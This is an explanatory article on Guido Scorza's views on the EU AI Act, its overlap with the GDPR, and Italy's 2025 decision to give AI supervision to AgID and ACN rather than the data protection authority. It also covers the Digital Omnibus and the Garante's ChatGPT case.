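# Guido Scorza on the EU AI Act and Italy's national AI law

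## Scorza, the two EU laws and the Italian authorities

Guido Scorza is an Italian technology lawyer who sat for five years on the board of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's independent data protection authority, and resigned in January 2026. During those years the European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and lets each member state choose who enforces most of them. The Garante asked for that role in Italy, but Parliament gave it to two government agencies in Law 132/2025, the national AI law of 23 September 2025. AgID (Agenzia per l'Italia digitale) works on digitalising public administration, and ACN (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale) handles cybersecurity. Scorza has commented on that choice and on how the AI Act relates to the GDPR, the EU's older law on personal data.

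Scorza has spent most of his career outside the Garante. A speaker's profile, *Mr Guido Scorza*, lists a doctorate in legal informatics and computer law from the University of Bologna, a founding partnership in the law firm E-Lex, and teaching posts going back to 2001. Before joining the Garante, whose job includes checking how the government uses data, he was legal adviser to Italy's innovation minister and ran national and European regulatory affairs for the digital team in the prime minister's office. He was also the Italian government's deputy representative on the committee that advises ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and a member of a policy subgroup in the Council of Europe's committee on AI regulation.

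He also writes extensively, both for newspapers and magazines (*Il Fatto Quotidiano*, *L'Espresso*, *Wired*) and in books. One book, with Alessandro Longo, examines how AI affects people's lives and freedoms. Another, with Michela Massimi, a colleague at the Garante, explains privacy to young people and their parents. Scorza and Massimi's *AI Act* (2025), written for an educational publisher, is a chapter-by-chapter guide to the new regulation.

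In his resignation statement, Scorza called the decision irrevocable and one of the most painful of his life. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reported that all four board members were under criminal investigation when he stepped down. Scorza denied any responsibility. He said he resigned because the authority had to win back public trust quickly, and nobody can protect a right as fragile as privacy without that trust.

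Scorza held one of the four seats on the board, which decides as a body. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, speaks for the authority and was still doing so on 2 July 2026, when he presented the annual report to Parliament, as Radiocor's *AI* reported. Scorza took part in the board's decisions during his years there, but they do not necessarily express his own opinion, and Stanzione's speeches are even weaker evidence of it.

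### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since May 2018 to nearly everyone who handles personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, a contract or a legal duty. The controller must also collect no more data than the purpose requires, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when the purpose is over. People can ask for a copy of their data, correct mistakes, object to a use and in many cases demand erasure. Article 22, the provision closest to AI, gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions made by a machine alone that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. A data protection authority in each country enforces the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover,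 whichever is higher.

The AI Act works more like product safety law. Its duties fall on whoever develops, sells or professionally uses an AI system, whether or not the system touches personal data, and they grow with the danger. It runs to 113 articles in thirteen chapters and, being a regulation, applies directly in every member state without a national law to copy it out. Scorza and Massimi sort AI systems into the usual four levels:

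- Unacceptable risk. The AI Act bans these uses. They include subliminal manipulation, scoring people by their social behaviour, and scraping faces from the internet or from security cameras to build recognition databases. Live facial recognition in public places is a half-exception: police may use it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, if a court or an independent administrative authority has authorised it.
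- High risk. This level covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys, cars and medical devices. It also covers AI in eight sensitive areas, which Annex III of the regulation sets out: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
- Limited risk. Here the main duty is openness. A customer-service chatbot falls in this class, and its users must know that they are talking to a machine.
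- Minimal risk. Spam filters are the standard example. The AI Act adds almost nothing for them, although the general rules on safety and privacy still hold.

Under the AI Act, a system in one of the Annex III areas is exempt from the strict duties for high-risk systems if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. But a system in these areas that profiles people is never exempt. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's traits, performance or behaviour.

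Most duties under the AI Act fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider. It must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale and write usable instructions. The employer, as deployer, must follow those instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system's performance and tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision. Because job applications contain personal data, the employer is also a controller under the GDPR. It needs a legal ground for processing the data and must respond to applicants who ask to see their files. A bad ranking can therefore raise questions under both laws,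 and these go to two different authorities unless the country has made one authority responsible for both.

The AI Act's largest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for banned uses. General-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. National authorities mainly supervise the systems that companies and public bodies build and use.

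The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. When Scorza and Massimi wrote in August 2025, the last stage was due on 2 August 2027. The EU has since amended the Act with the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which Casalini, Stringhi and Zampone (2026), in *Osservatorio*, include in their digest of new law. According to Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, transparency duties and fines apply to businesses from 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties do not apply until 2027. Italy's authorities are therefore in place before most of the high-risk rules they are meant to enforce take effect.

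### What Article 70 asks of each country

Article 70 of the AI Act, as worded in 2024, requires every member state to set up or designate "at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority".

The notifying authority has the narrower job of approving and monitoring the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems before they can go on sale. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system. Outside certification applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products, such as medical devices, that often needed it already.

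The market surveillance authority deals with systems already on sale or in use. It can inspect them, demand documents, order corrections, pull a system from the market and impose sanctions. Providers must report serious incidents to it within fifteen days of learning of them, and any person or company with reason to suspect a breach can send it a complaint. Italian arguments about who should supervise AI are mostly about this role.

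Article 70 requires the authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" to "safeguard the objectivity of their activities and tasks". Their members must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. As long as a country respects those principles, it may give the work to one body or several to suit its own organisation. It must also provide adequate money and staff, including expertise in AI, computing, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. One market surveillance authority acts as the single point of contact for the rest of the EU. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Italy's law came about seven weeks late.

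Article 70 does not specify who appoints the heads of these authorities, how long they serve, or whether a minister may give them orders. The GDPR is much more specific about data protection authorities. Under its Article 52, they must act "with complete independence", their members must "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody", and the state must give them their own staff and a separate public budget. Under Article 53, members can lose their posts early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job.

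### The Garante, AgID and ACN

Italy had to make its choice within that framework, because an EU regulation prevails over an Italian statute, a rule the Italian Constitutional Court accepted in its *Granital* judgment of 1984. Parliament's research staff reminded deputies of this in their dossier on the bill, Servizio Studi di Senato e Camera's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). In the official text of the law, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), Article 1 requires courts and officials to interpret the law in line with the AI Act, and Article 3 rules out any duties for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The choice of authorities was one of the matters the EU had left to Italy.

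Italy's first data protection law, passed in 1996, created the Garante. Under the Privacy Code (Legislative Decree 196/2003), the Chamber of Deputies elects two of its four members and the Senate elects the other two, all for a single seven-year term. The members choose a president from among themselves, who has the deciding vote in a tie. Ministers have no part in these choices, though the parties in parliament do. The Garante is funded from a dedicated fund in the state budget. Long before it dealt with AI, it was handling complaints, inspecting companies and public offices, issuing fines, and giving opinions on government drafts that affect personal data. It still gives such opinions, including one on the draft decree on the powers of the AI authorities (Garante Privacy, 2026).

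The government set up AgID in 2012 by decree-law 83/2012, under the supervision of the prime minister or a delegated minister, who also appoints the director general for three years after a public call for candidates. AgID has worked mainly on the digital side of the Italian state. It maintains the rules for SPID, the login that Italians use for public services, and drafts the three-year plan for information technology in public administration. It also has some experience as a supervisor, because it oversees the companies that provide certified email and qualified electronic signatures.

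ACN is younger, created by decree-law 82/2021. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss its director general, and has overall responsibility for the country's cybersecurity policy. The agency runs the national team that responds to computer attacks, sets security requirements for networks the country depends on, and tests technology before it goes into them. Some of this is national security work. Article 6 of Law 132/2025, the law under which ACN supervises AI, excludes that work from the law's scope, along with the national security work of the intelligence services and the armed forces.

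The state budget is the main source of money for all three, so they differ more in how appointments are made than in how they are funded. The new role came with no new funds. According to the Italian government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the costing that accompanied the draft decree, the authorities are to carry out their tasks with the people, equipment and money they already have.

Law 132/2025 did not make the Garante one of the national AI authorities, but the Garante kept its existing powers. The record of the Senate's sitting of 17 September 2025, Senato della Repubblica (2025), notes that Article 20, which covers those authorities, leaves intact the powers of the Garante and of AGCOM, the communications regulator. The law also gives the Garante a role in medical research. Under Article 8, hospitals and other researchers who process personal data to develop medical AI must notify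 it first, and may start after thirty days if it has not blocked them.

### Timeline

- 13 March 2024: the European Parliament approves the AI Act. The Council, where the national governments sit, approves it on 21 May, and it enters into force on 1 August.
- 20 May 2024: the Italian government presents its AI bill to the Senate, one day before the Council's vote on the AI Act.
- 20 March 2025: the Senate passes the bill at first reading. The Chamber of Deputies amends it on 25 June, as the Senate's print of the two versions shows (Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo* (2025) sets them side by side), and the bill goes back to the Senate, which passes it on 17 September.
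- 23 September 2025: the bill becomes Law 132/2025. It takes effect on 10 October and makes Italy the first EU country with a framework law on AI, according to the law firm memo Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025).
- January 2026: Scorza resigns from the board of the Garante.
- June and July 2026: the cabinet gives preliminary approval to the draft decree on the powers of the AI authorities. The Senate receives it on 3 July, the date on Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), and the Garante delivers its opinion later that month.
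- 30 September 2026: a companion decree, 160/2026, takes effect. It deals with liability and facial recognition, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) explains, and is easy to confuse with the decree on the authorities.
- 7 October 2026: the government adopts the decree on the authorities as Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force from 23 October. AgID and ACN keep the main roles, but the Garante receives a share of market surveillance after all, as Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) sets out.

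## Scorza on the AI Act and what the GDPR teaches about it

The guide that Scorza wrote with Michela Massimi in August 2025 is mostly explanation, but it opens with an argument. The EU was the first in the world to pass a comprehensive AI law, and Scorza and Massimi think that little more than three years was quick for so complex a subject. But they think the race that matters is between states and industry, so being the first to legislate isn't enough. States lose that race if companies determine how AI affects society simply by releasing products that shape people's lives sooner and more than the law does.

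The history of the AI Act partly supports them. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to add one partway through the legislative process. Later revisions will take time too. The Commission is due to review the whole regulation by August 2029 and every four years after that, although it can add uses to the high-risk list between reviews.

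Scorza had voiced stronger doubts in 2024 at Ital-IA, a conference run by CINI, the Italian universities' computer science consortium. The government's AI bill had only just reached Parliament, and he shared the panel with officials from AgID and ACN. CINI's *AI Act: quali prospettive per l'Italia?* (2024) paraphrases the speakers rather than quoting them. Scorza cited Stefano Rodotà, the Garante's first president, on how technology often shapes people's lives more than laws do. When he resigned from the Garante, Scorza wrote that he had dreamed of the job since meeting Rodotà thirty years earlier.

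### Certification and small firms

Scorza doubted that certification could work for AI. He argued that companies launch products faster than anyone can certify them, and that rules can be out of date soon after they take effect. He also considered the GDPR's certification schemes complicated and ineffective. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, approved the first EU-wide certification seal only in October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply.

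This objection applies to less of the AI Act than it seems to, because the providers of most Annex III systems check their own products. Ernesto Damiani, CINI's president, told the panel that there would be no real certification of AI, only a duty to comply. Companies would be responsible for meeting that duty, and authorities would verify that they had. But providers still need something to check their products against, and the technical standards came late. In the preamble to the digital omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators acknowledged that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

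Scorza also worried that many businesses that use AI would struggle to comply because there are not enough specialists to hire. He said large companies can afford to follow the rules, which gives them an advantage, while some small ones will end up operating outside the law because they have little money and more pressing concerns.

Antonio Palumbo, speaking for the Naples branch of the employers' federation Confindustria, described something close to this as normal practice. He said companies already use many AI applications that nobody has formally certified, and follow their own values instead of waiting for precise rules that may soon change. He added that the first company to bring a dominant product to market often sets the standard for everyone else, which is the outcome Scorza and Massimi warn against.

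### Mazzini's reply

The chair then turned to Gabriele Mazzini, whom CINI's summary calls the "architect" of the AI Act. Mazzini agreed with Damiani that the producer remains responsible for conformity even when an outside body assesses the product. He thought the approach to medical devices and machine-learning software could extend to AI more widely. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had been looking since 2017 for ways to approve products that keep changing after sale. Mazzini conceded that this was still new, but said the Commission had kept its standards high to steer the technology in the direction it thought right for Europe.

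Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the first assessment (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company whose software keeps learning can therefore describe the expected changes in advance and assess them once.

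Scorza answered that AI has no clear perimeter. Relatively few companies make medical devices, but a great many could make AI systems. His answer doesn't rebut Mazzini's point about changing software, so the remaining dispute is about how many companies the rules would affect. Paolo Atzeni of ACN had already given the panel a partial answer when he said that the AI Act scales its duties to the risk, which makes it flexible enough to cover unforeseen situations. That helps the makers of spam filters, but it does much less for companies in hiring, where even a small start-up with a tool that profiles applicants is the provider of a high-risk system.

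### Accountability and a few principles

Scorza accepted that if Europe was going to set rules, it should set the bar high, but he doubted that very ambitious rules would work. He based this doubt on the GDPR. After four years at the Garante, he still considered it an excellent law and a model for the world, but many of its provisions remained unapplied.

He singled out the "one-stop-shop", under which a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main base. That authority investigates and drafts a decision, the others can object, and the European Data Protection Board settles any remaining dispute. The system is meant to produce the same answer everywhere, but Scorza said it takes too long for technology that changes so quickly. For example, Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December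 2018 and fined the company €225 million in September 2021. The EU has since accepted part of the criticism and adopted a regulation in November 2025 that sets a normal limit of fifteen months for cross-border investigations.

Scorza proposed relying instead on accountability, the GDPR principle that an organisation decides how to comply and must be able to show that its choices were sound. He suggested that legislators agree on a short set of fundamental principles, and that regulators then work day to day on rules to guide the market. His example was the subscription policies that newspaper publishers had introduced without warning, probably the banners that ask readers to accept tracking or pay. A regulator working from principles could respond without waiting for a new law.

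The GDPR's record counts partly against this proposal, because the GDPR already rests on principles and accountability. If much of it remains unapplied, a shorter law would not by itself produce more enforcement. Regulators who make rules case by case also need staff who understand the technology. Scorza said at a 2024 privacy conference in Washington that an Italian public body can hardly compete with private companies for such staff on pay or careers, according to TechTarget's *GDPR, EU AI Act will overlap as businesses face enforcement*. A small firm without a lawyer may also find a broad principle harder to follow than a checklist.

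The AI Act does not copy the GDPR's one-stop-shop. The omnibus centralises enforcement further by making the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That may be faster than asking every national authority, but it does not help the many small producers that Scorza had in mind.

### How the two laws fit together

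Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, and EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications still applies wherever the Act involves personal data. A provider therefore can't use a successful conformity assessment as its legal ground for processing someone's data. An employer that has a valid legal ground must still meet its duties under the AI Act.

The article allows for two special rules. Article 4a permits some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects in a regulatory sandbox, a test environment that an authority supervises.

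At the Washington conference, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board, said Europe already had a law that regulates AI, "the good old GDPR". The GDPR applies only to personal data, but she thought it could cover the vast majority of AI uses.

### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose an Italian company receives 2,000 applications for twenty posts. It buys software that ranks them, and its recruiters read only the top hundred. Once the high-risk rules apply, the main duties are these:

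| Stage | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The software company manages risks, documents and assesses the system, and enters it in a public EU database. The employer trains the people who will oversee it. | The employer chooses a legal ground and, because the risk to applicants is high, assesses the impact on them. |
| Collecting applications | The employer checks that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them. | The employer asks only for data it needs and tells applicants how it will use them. |
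| Choosing candidates | The employer tells applicants that AI plays a part. A competent person oversees the system and can override it. | The employer may not leave the decision to software alone unless an exception applies. |
| Afterwards | The employer keeps the system's logs, normally for at least six months, and reports serious incidents. | The employer answers requests for access and correction, and deletes data it no longer needs. |

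The laws overlap most closely on human review. In this example, 1,900 people lose their chance without anyone reading their applications, which makes Article 22 of the GDPR relevant. Having a recruiter merely approve the list would not solve the problem, because Vitale (2026) stresses in *GDPR e IA* that human intervention has to be real and not just a signature. The EU Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. A ranking that determines whose application gets read looks much the same.

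The GDPR entitles a rejected job applicant to meaningful information about the logic involved if software alone made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system, and requires the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Manis (2026), in *Decisioni automatizzate tra GDPR e AI Act*, presents Article 86 as a response to the opacity of such systems in areas like employment and essential services.

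Testing for bias is harder to reconcile with data protection. The tester needs to know which applicants are disabled to find out whether the software marks them down, but the GDPR restricts the use of health data. Article 4a permits the test only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The tester must secure the health data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also keep them from other parties, which, read literally, stops the employer from simply sending applicants' health records to the software company for checking.

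The fines overlap too. Scorza and Massimi put the maximum fine for breaching many of the AI Act's specific duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The GDPR's top tier of fines is higher and covers breaches of Article 22, so an employer that unlawfully lets software reject applicants risks the larger fine under the GDPR. The AI Act also lets countries keep rules that protect workers better, and Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 already bars employers from investigating applicants' political, religious or trade union opinions.

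### The digital omnibus

The employer in this example does not yet have to do most of what the AI Act column lists. The European Union's omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline for hiring software.

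Even after the new date, a company that launched its ranking software in November 2027 can go on selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The GDPR applies to that software throughout, so it remains applicants' main protection for the next year.

Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to read emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job candidates. The transparency duties are also in force, so a chatbot that conducts a first interview must make clear that it is a machine.

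The omnibus changed less about the relation between the two laws. The new wording of Article 2(7) still leaves the GDPR intact. The main change is Article 4a, which replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers and providers of other systems may now also use sensitive data for bias checks under the same safeguards, so the employer could run its own test.

The omnibus also addresses some of Scorza's worries about small firms. All small and medium-sized companies can now meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option previously open only to the smallest. Employers and providers must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. These changes reduce the work but don't provide the specialists Scorza said small firms could not find.

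Scorza does not appear to have commented publicly on the omnibus, or on how the two laws fit together since he resigned. In 2025 he was still speaking often about AI and privacy. He gave a talk on balancing the two at AI Week, a trade fair in Milan (*Artificial Intelligence and Privacy, state of the art*, 2025), and discussed AI regulation on the Legal4Tech podcast (listed under *Videointerviste* on guidoscorza.it).

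In November 2025, alongside the AI omnibus, the Commission presented a separate proposal to change the GDPR itself, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* explains. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, its new Article 88c would confirm that companies may train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent. In a joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection bodies opposed another part of the proposal, which would change the definition of personal data.

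Stanzione, speaking for the Garante, told deputies in May 2026 that the proposal would deeply affect the GDPR, including its rules on automated decisions, especially those connected with contracts. He welcomed simpler rules on reporting data breaches and assessing privacy risks (Camera dei deputati, 2026). For job applicants, the most important change is to the rules on automated decisions in Article 22. The Commission's draft would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

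## The case for data protection authorities as AI supervisors

Scorza began his remarks at the 2024 Ital-IA panel with the question of who should supervise AI, and raised his doubts about certification late in the panel. He started from a statement by the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. A few days earlier, she had said that AI gives less democratic systems an extra advantage, because it becomes more precise with more data, and the countries with the most data to process are those without privacy rights. According to CINI's summary, Scorza read her statement aloud and said it showed a deep awareness of how rules on personal data affect democracy.

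He then argued that the state needs a clear line between promoting AI and protecting people from it, above all where the government itself uses AI. Her government's bill did not follow this argument. Independent oversight of government is already delicate, he said, because the government funds the agencies that oversee it.

The Garante made the rest of the case in three documents of the same year. In February its president, Stanzione, submitted a written memo, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies. On 25 March he wrote to Meloni and the presidents of both houses. He alone signed that letter, Stanzione's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024), although he thanks its readers also on the board's behalf. The third document, Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge* (2024), is the opinion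 on the AI bill that the board formally adopted on 2 August, with Scorza present.

### Independence from the government

Just before Scorza spoke, Paolo Atzeni had told the panel that the bill would have ACN inspect AI systems, impose sanctions and promote AI in cybersecurity. AgID would promote AI more generally and approve the bodies that certify it. Both agencies would therefore combine the promotion and supervision that Scorza distinguished. An agency that has spent years encouraging public offices to adopt AI has a reason to play down problems with it. If the office is a ministry, the agency's head was also appointed by the government that ministry belongs to.

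The point about funding is weaker, because it would disqualify the Garante too. CINI's paraphrase does not make clear whether Scorza meant to include his own authority. His argument is stronger if it rests on who can appoint and dismiss the supervisor.

Stanzione made the argument in constitutional terms. Citing the philosopher Norberto Bobbio, he told deputies that basic freedoms limit majority rule. A government answers to a majority, and so, indirectly, does an agency it directs. But the AI Act is partly meant to protect individuals, including those the majority cares little about. In the March letter, he treated Article 70's requirement of independence and impartiality as a direct consequence of that purpose.

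The EU's own arrangements only partly support Scorza. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency. In *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Marco Cappai takes this as a sign that applying the AI Act involves policy as well as law. But when EU institutions themselves use AI, Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent body, the competent authority. The EU therefore follows Scorza's rule in the case that concerned him most, a public administration's own use of AI.

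Cappai also wants to keep political direction and independent supervision as far apart as possible, and he applies this to the Garante. In August the Garante's board had asked to give an opinion on the national AI strategy. Cappai considers the strategy political work that the Garante need not, and perhaps should not, take part in. Giving an opinion is a much smaller role than writing the strategy, but a supervisor that has commented on a plan may find it harder to criticise the results.

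### Personal data as the common ground

Stanzione's main argument in February was that data protection law already regulates the core of AI, namely the use of personal data to train algorithms and make automated decisions. This allowed the Garante to act against ChatGPT and the chatbot Replika before the AI Act existed. He pointed to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and its requirement that data be accurate, which helps prevent bias. He added that the AI Act is partly based on the same treaty article as the GDPR and borrows several of the GDPR's tools, such as impact assessments.

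In March, Scorza argued that the Garante would continue to examine most AI systems whoever enforced the AI Act, because EU primary law requires an independent authority to check how others use personal data. He warned that a second authority would lead to disputes over who decides and would double the paperwork for companies and public offices. If Italy still chose a second authority, he argued, it would have to coordinate the two properly or breach EU law.

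The premise is largely right for the high-risk uses in Annex III. Seven of the eight areas mostly involve decisions about people, from school admissions to asylum claims, and these are hard to make without personal data. The exception is critical infrastructure, where software can balance an electricity grid without such data. The premise is weaker for AI in products. Judging whether the AI in a lift or an industrial robot fails safely requires engineering expertise much more than knowledge of privacy law.

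Cappai describes the AI Act as part product-safety law and part rights law. Safety and rights are usually compatible goals, but more reliable software may need more data, or more sensitive data, while the GDPR requires controllers to collect as little as possible. Where the law allows several readings, a supervisor may choose a stricter or a looser one, and Cappai thinks the Garante's record on generative AI suggests it would choose the stricter.

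His example is a September 2024 agreement between OpenAI and GEDI, the publisher of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It let OpenAI use GEDI's articles to answer questions about the news and to train its models. Such a licence lets a publisher profit from its copyright, which EU law also protects as a fundamental right. The Garante looked at the personal data in the articles and, in November, warned both companies that the deal might breach the GDPR.

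Scorza had raised similar doubts in May, in an article that Cappai quotes. He questioned whether journalists who assign their rights to a publisher also let it sell their work as training material. He wrote that training has nothing to do with the freedom to report news, because a model's output is only statistically plausible. A copyright regulator might have welcomed the same deal, which is a reason to give the AI supervisor a wider remit than privacy, or at least to make it consult bodies that protect other rights.

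Cappai also argues that choosing another authority would not in itself breach the AI Act or harm data protection, since the GDPR and the Garante's powers would stay in place. Stanzione had warned that failing to coordinate would be a breach, which is not quite the claim Cappai rejects.

### What Article 74(8) reserves

Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers the systems where Scorza's concern about government is most pressing, namely high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems in those fields. In the March letter, Stanzione quoted the article as requiring countries to make their data protection authorities the market surveillance authorities for these systems. He said data protection authorities are the only ones for which the Act reserves powers.

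Both claims are overstated. He omits the end of the sentence he quotes, which Cappai gives in full and which also lets a country choose "any other authority" that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Article 74(6) reserves the supervision of AI in financial services for the financial supervisors, which in Italy are the Bank of Italy, CONSOB for securities and IVASS for insurance.

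Still, the alternative gives a government less freedom than it seems to, because the directive's conditions are much like the GDPR's and include complete independence and protection against early dismissal. ACN and AgID both answer to the government, so they could hardly qualify as they stand. Stanzione overstated the rule, but its practical effect in Italy was close to what he described. The Garante was the obvious candidate unless Parliament found or created another body that met the conditions.

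Article 74(8) also counts against his broader argument. If Article 70 already required this much independence from every AI authority, the legislators would have had no need to add it for these systems. More likely, they wanted the strictest independence for police, borders and courts and accepted less elsewhere. Article 74(8) therefore leaves out some government uses that Scorza's argument would cover, such as a council's use of a high-risk AI system to decide who receives a welfare benefit.

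By August the Garante was asking for less. The board gave the bill a favourable opinion with conditions. It took note of the government's choice of authorities, while repeating what Stanzione had written in March, and asked for the Article 74(8) role even if it got nothing more. It also asked for:

- the power to authorise police use of live facial recognition;
- a seat on the committee that coordinates the AI authorities with other public bodies;
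- the files of any AgID or ACN case that raises data protection issues, and a chance to give its opinion on them;
- a part in setting up regulatory sandboxes.

### A single authority with a head start

The previous government had told Parliament that the AI Act would take too long to implement and would require skills that member states hardly had. Stanzione also told deputies that the Garante could start quickly and at lower cost because it had years of experience with automated decisions. It had set up an AI unit in 2021, before any other European data protection authority, and had signed a three-year agreement with CINI in 2022.

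The Garante's earlier cases support the claim that it has experience with AI. It had dealt with AI in tax enforcement and healthcare, and in March 2021 it objected to Sari Real Time, a live facial recognition system for the Italian police. That June it ruled on how the delivery company Foodinho used algorithms to manage its riders. Stanzione told the committee that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, had fully upheld the Foodinho decision in 2023.

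The European Data Protection Board made the same case for the whole EU in its Statement 3/2024 of 16 July 2024. It had first proposed the idea with the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2021. By Cappai's account, the Board argued that data protection authorities already had the necessary expertise, partly because they had followed the drafting of the AI Act and handled automated decisions. It also argued that they would give companies and the public a single point of contact. Longinidou, in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, quotes the Board as calling these authorities "indispensable actors" in deploying AI safely. According to TechTarget, the Board's chair, Anu Talus, had already said in Washington that many of its members had enforced the law in AI cases.

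The Board was recommending its own members for the job, so its support adds little independent weight to the Garante's case, and its arguments have to be judged on their merits.

The single point of contact would be convenient, because an organisation that must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights can build on its GDPR impact assessment, and one authority could read both. The more uniform enforcement across Europe that the Board promised in 2021 is less certain, because it depends on other countries making the same choice. Longinidou notes that Spain created a separate AI agency, while the Dutch data protection authority and other Dutch supervisors proposed that the authority take the lead.

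The Board also said that its members would need more staff and money, which is hard to reconcile with Stanzione's promise of savings. Longinidou warns that these authorities already have many tasks and few resources, and that a double role could blur the distinction between the two laws.

Scorza's remark about how hard it is to hire technical staff also supports this argument, because he was talking about Italian public bodies in general, and AgID and ACN have to recruit from the same market. But experience with the GDPR doesn't make an authority able to test a model. Article 77 of the AI Act partly addresses this. An authority that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents don't show whether a high-risk system has breached the law. The Garante could therefore draw on ACN's engineers without running AI supervision itself.

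The head start also matters less than it did in 2024, because most Annex III duties now begin in December 2027, which gives AgID and ACN more time to prepare.

### ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante blocked ChatGPT in Italy with an urgent order on 30 March 2023, which its board ratified nine days later. On 11 April, the Garante suspended the block and told OpenAI what to change. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground before training on personal data and had no system for checking users' ages.

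The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. In February 2024, weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the GDPR's one-stop-shop began to apply. The Garante sent Ireland the material on breaches it considered ongoing and continued to handle those it considered complete. The court rejected that distinction and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet made its final decision.

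*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, objects that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, in which case nobody could punish it. The article applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that a dozen European authorities are investigating. If the company opened an EU office and had it recognised shortly before the first fine, all their cases could fail. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the ruling came out, and does not appear to have announced an appeal since.

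The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But the same commentary credits the 2023 block with getting OpenAI, within weeks, to publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduce an age check. Ireland's authority also persuaded Meta, without a fine, to delay training on Europeans' public posts by nearly a year.

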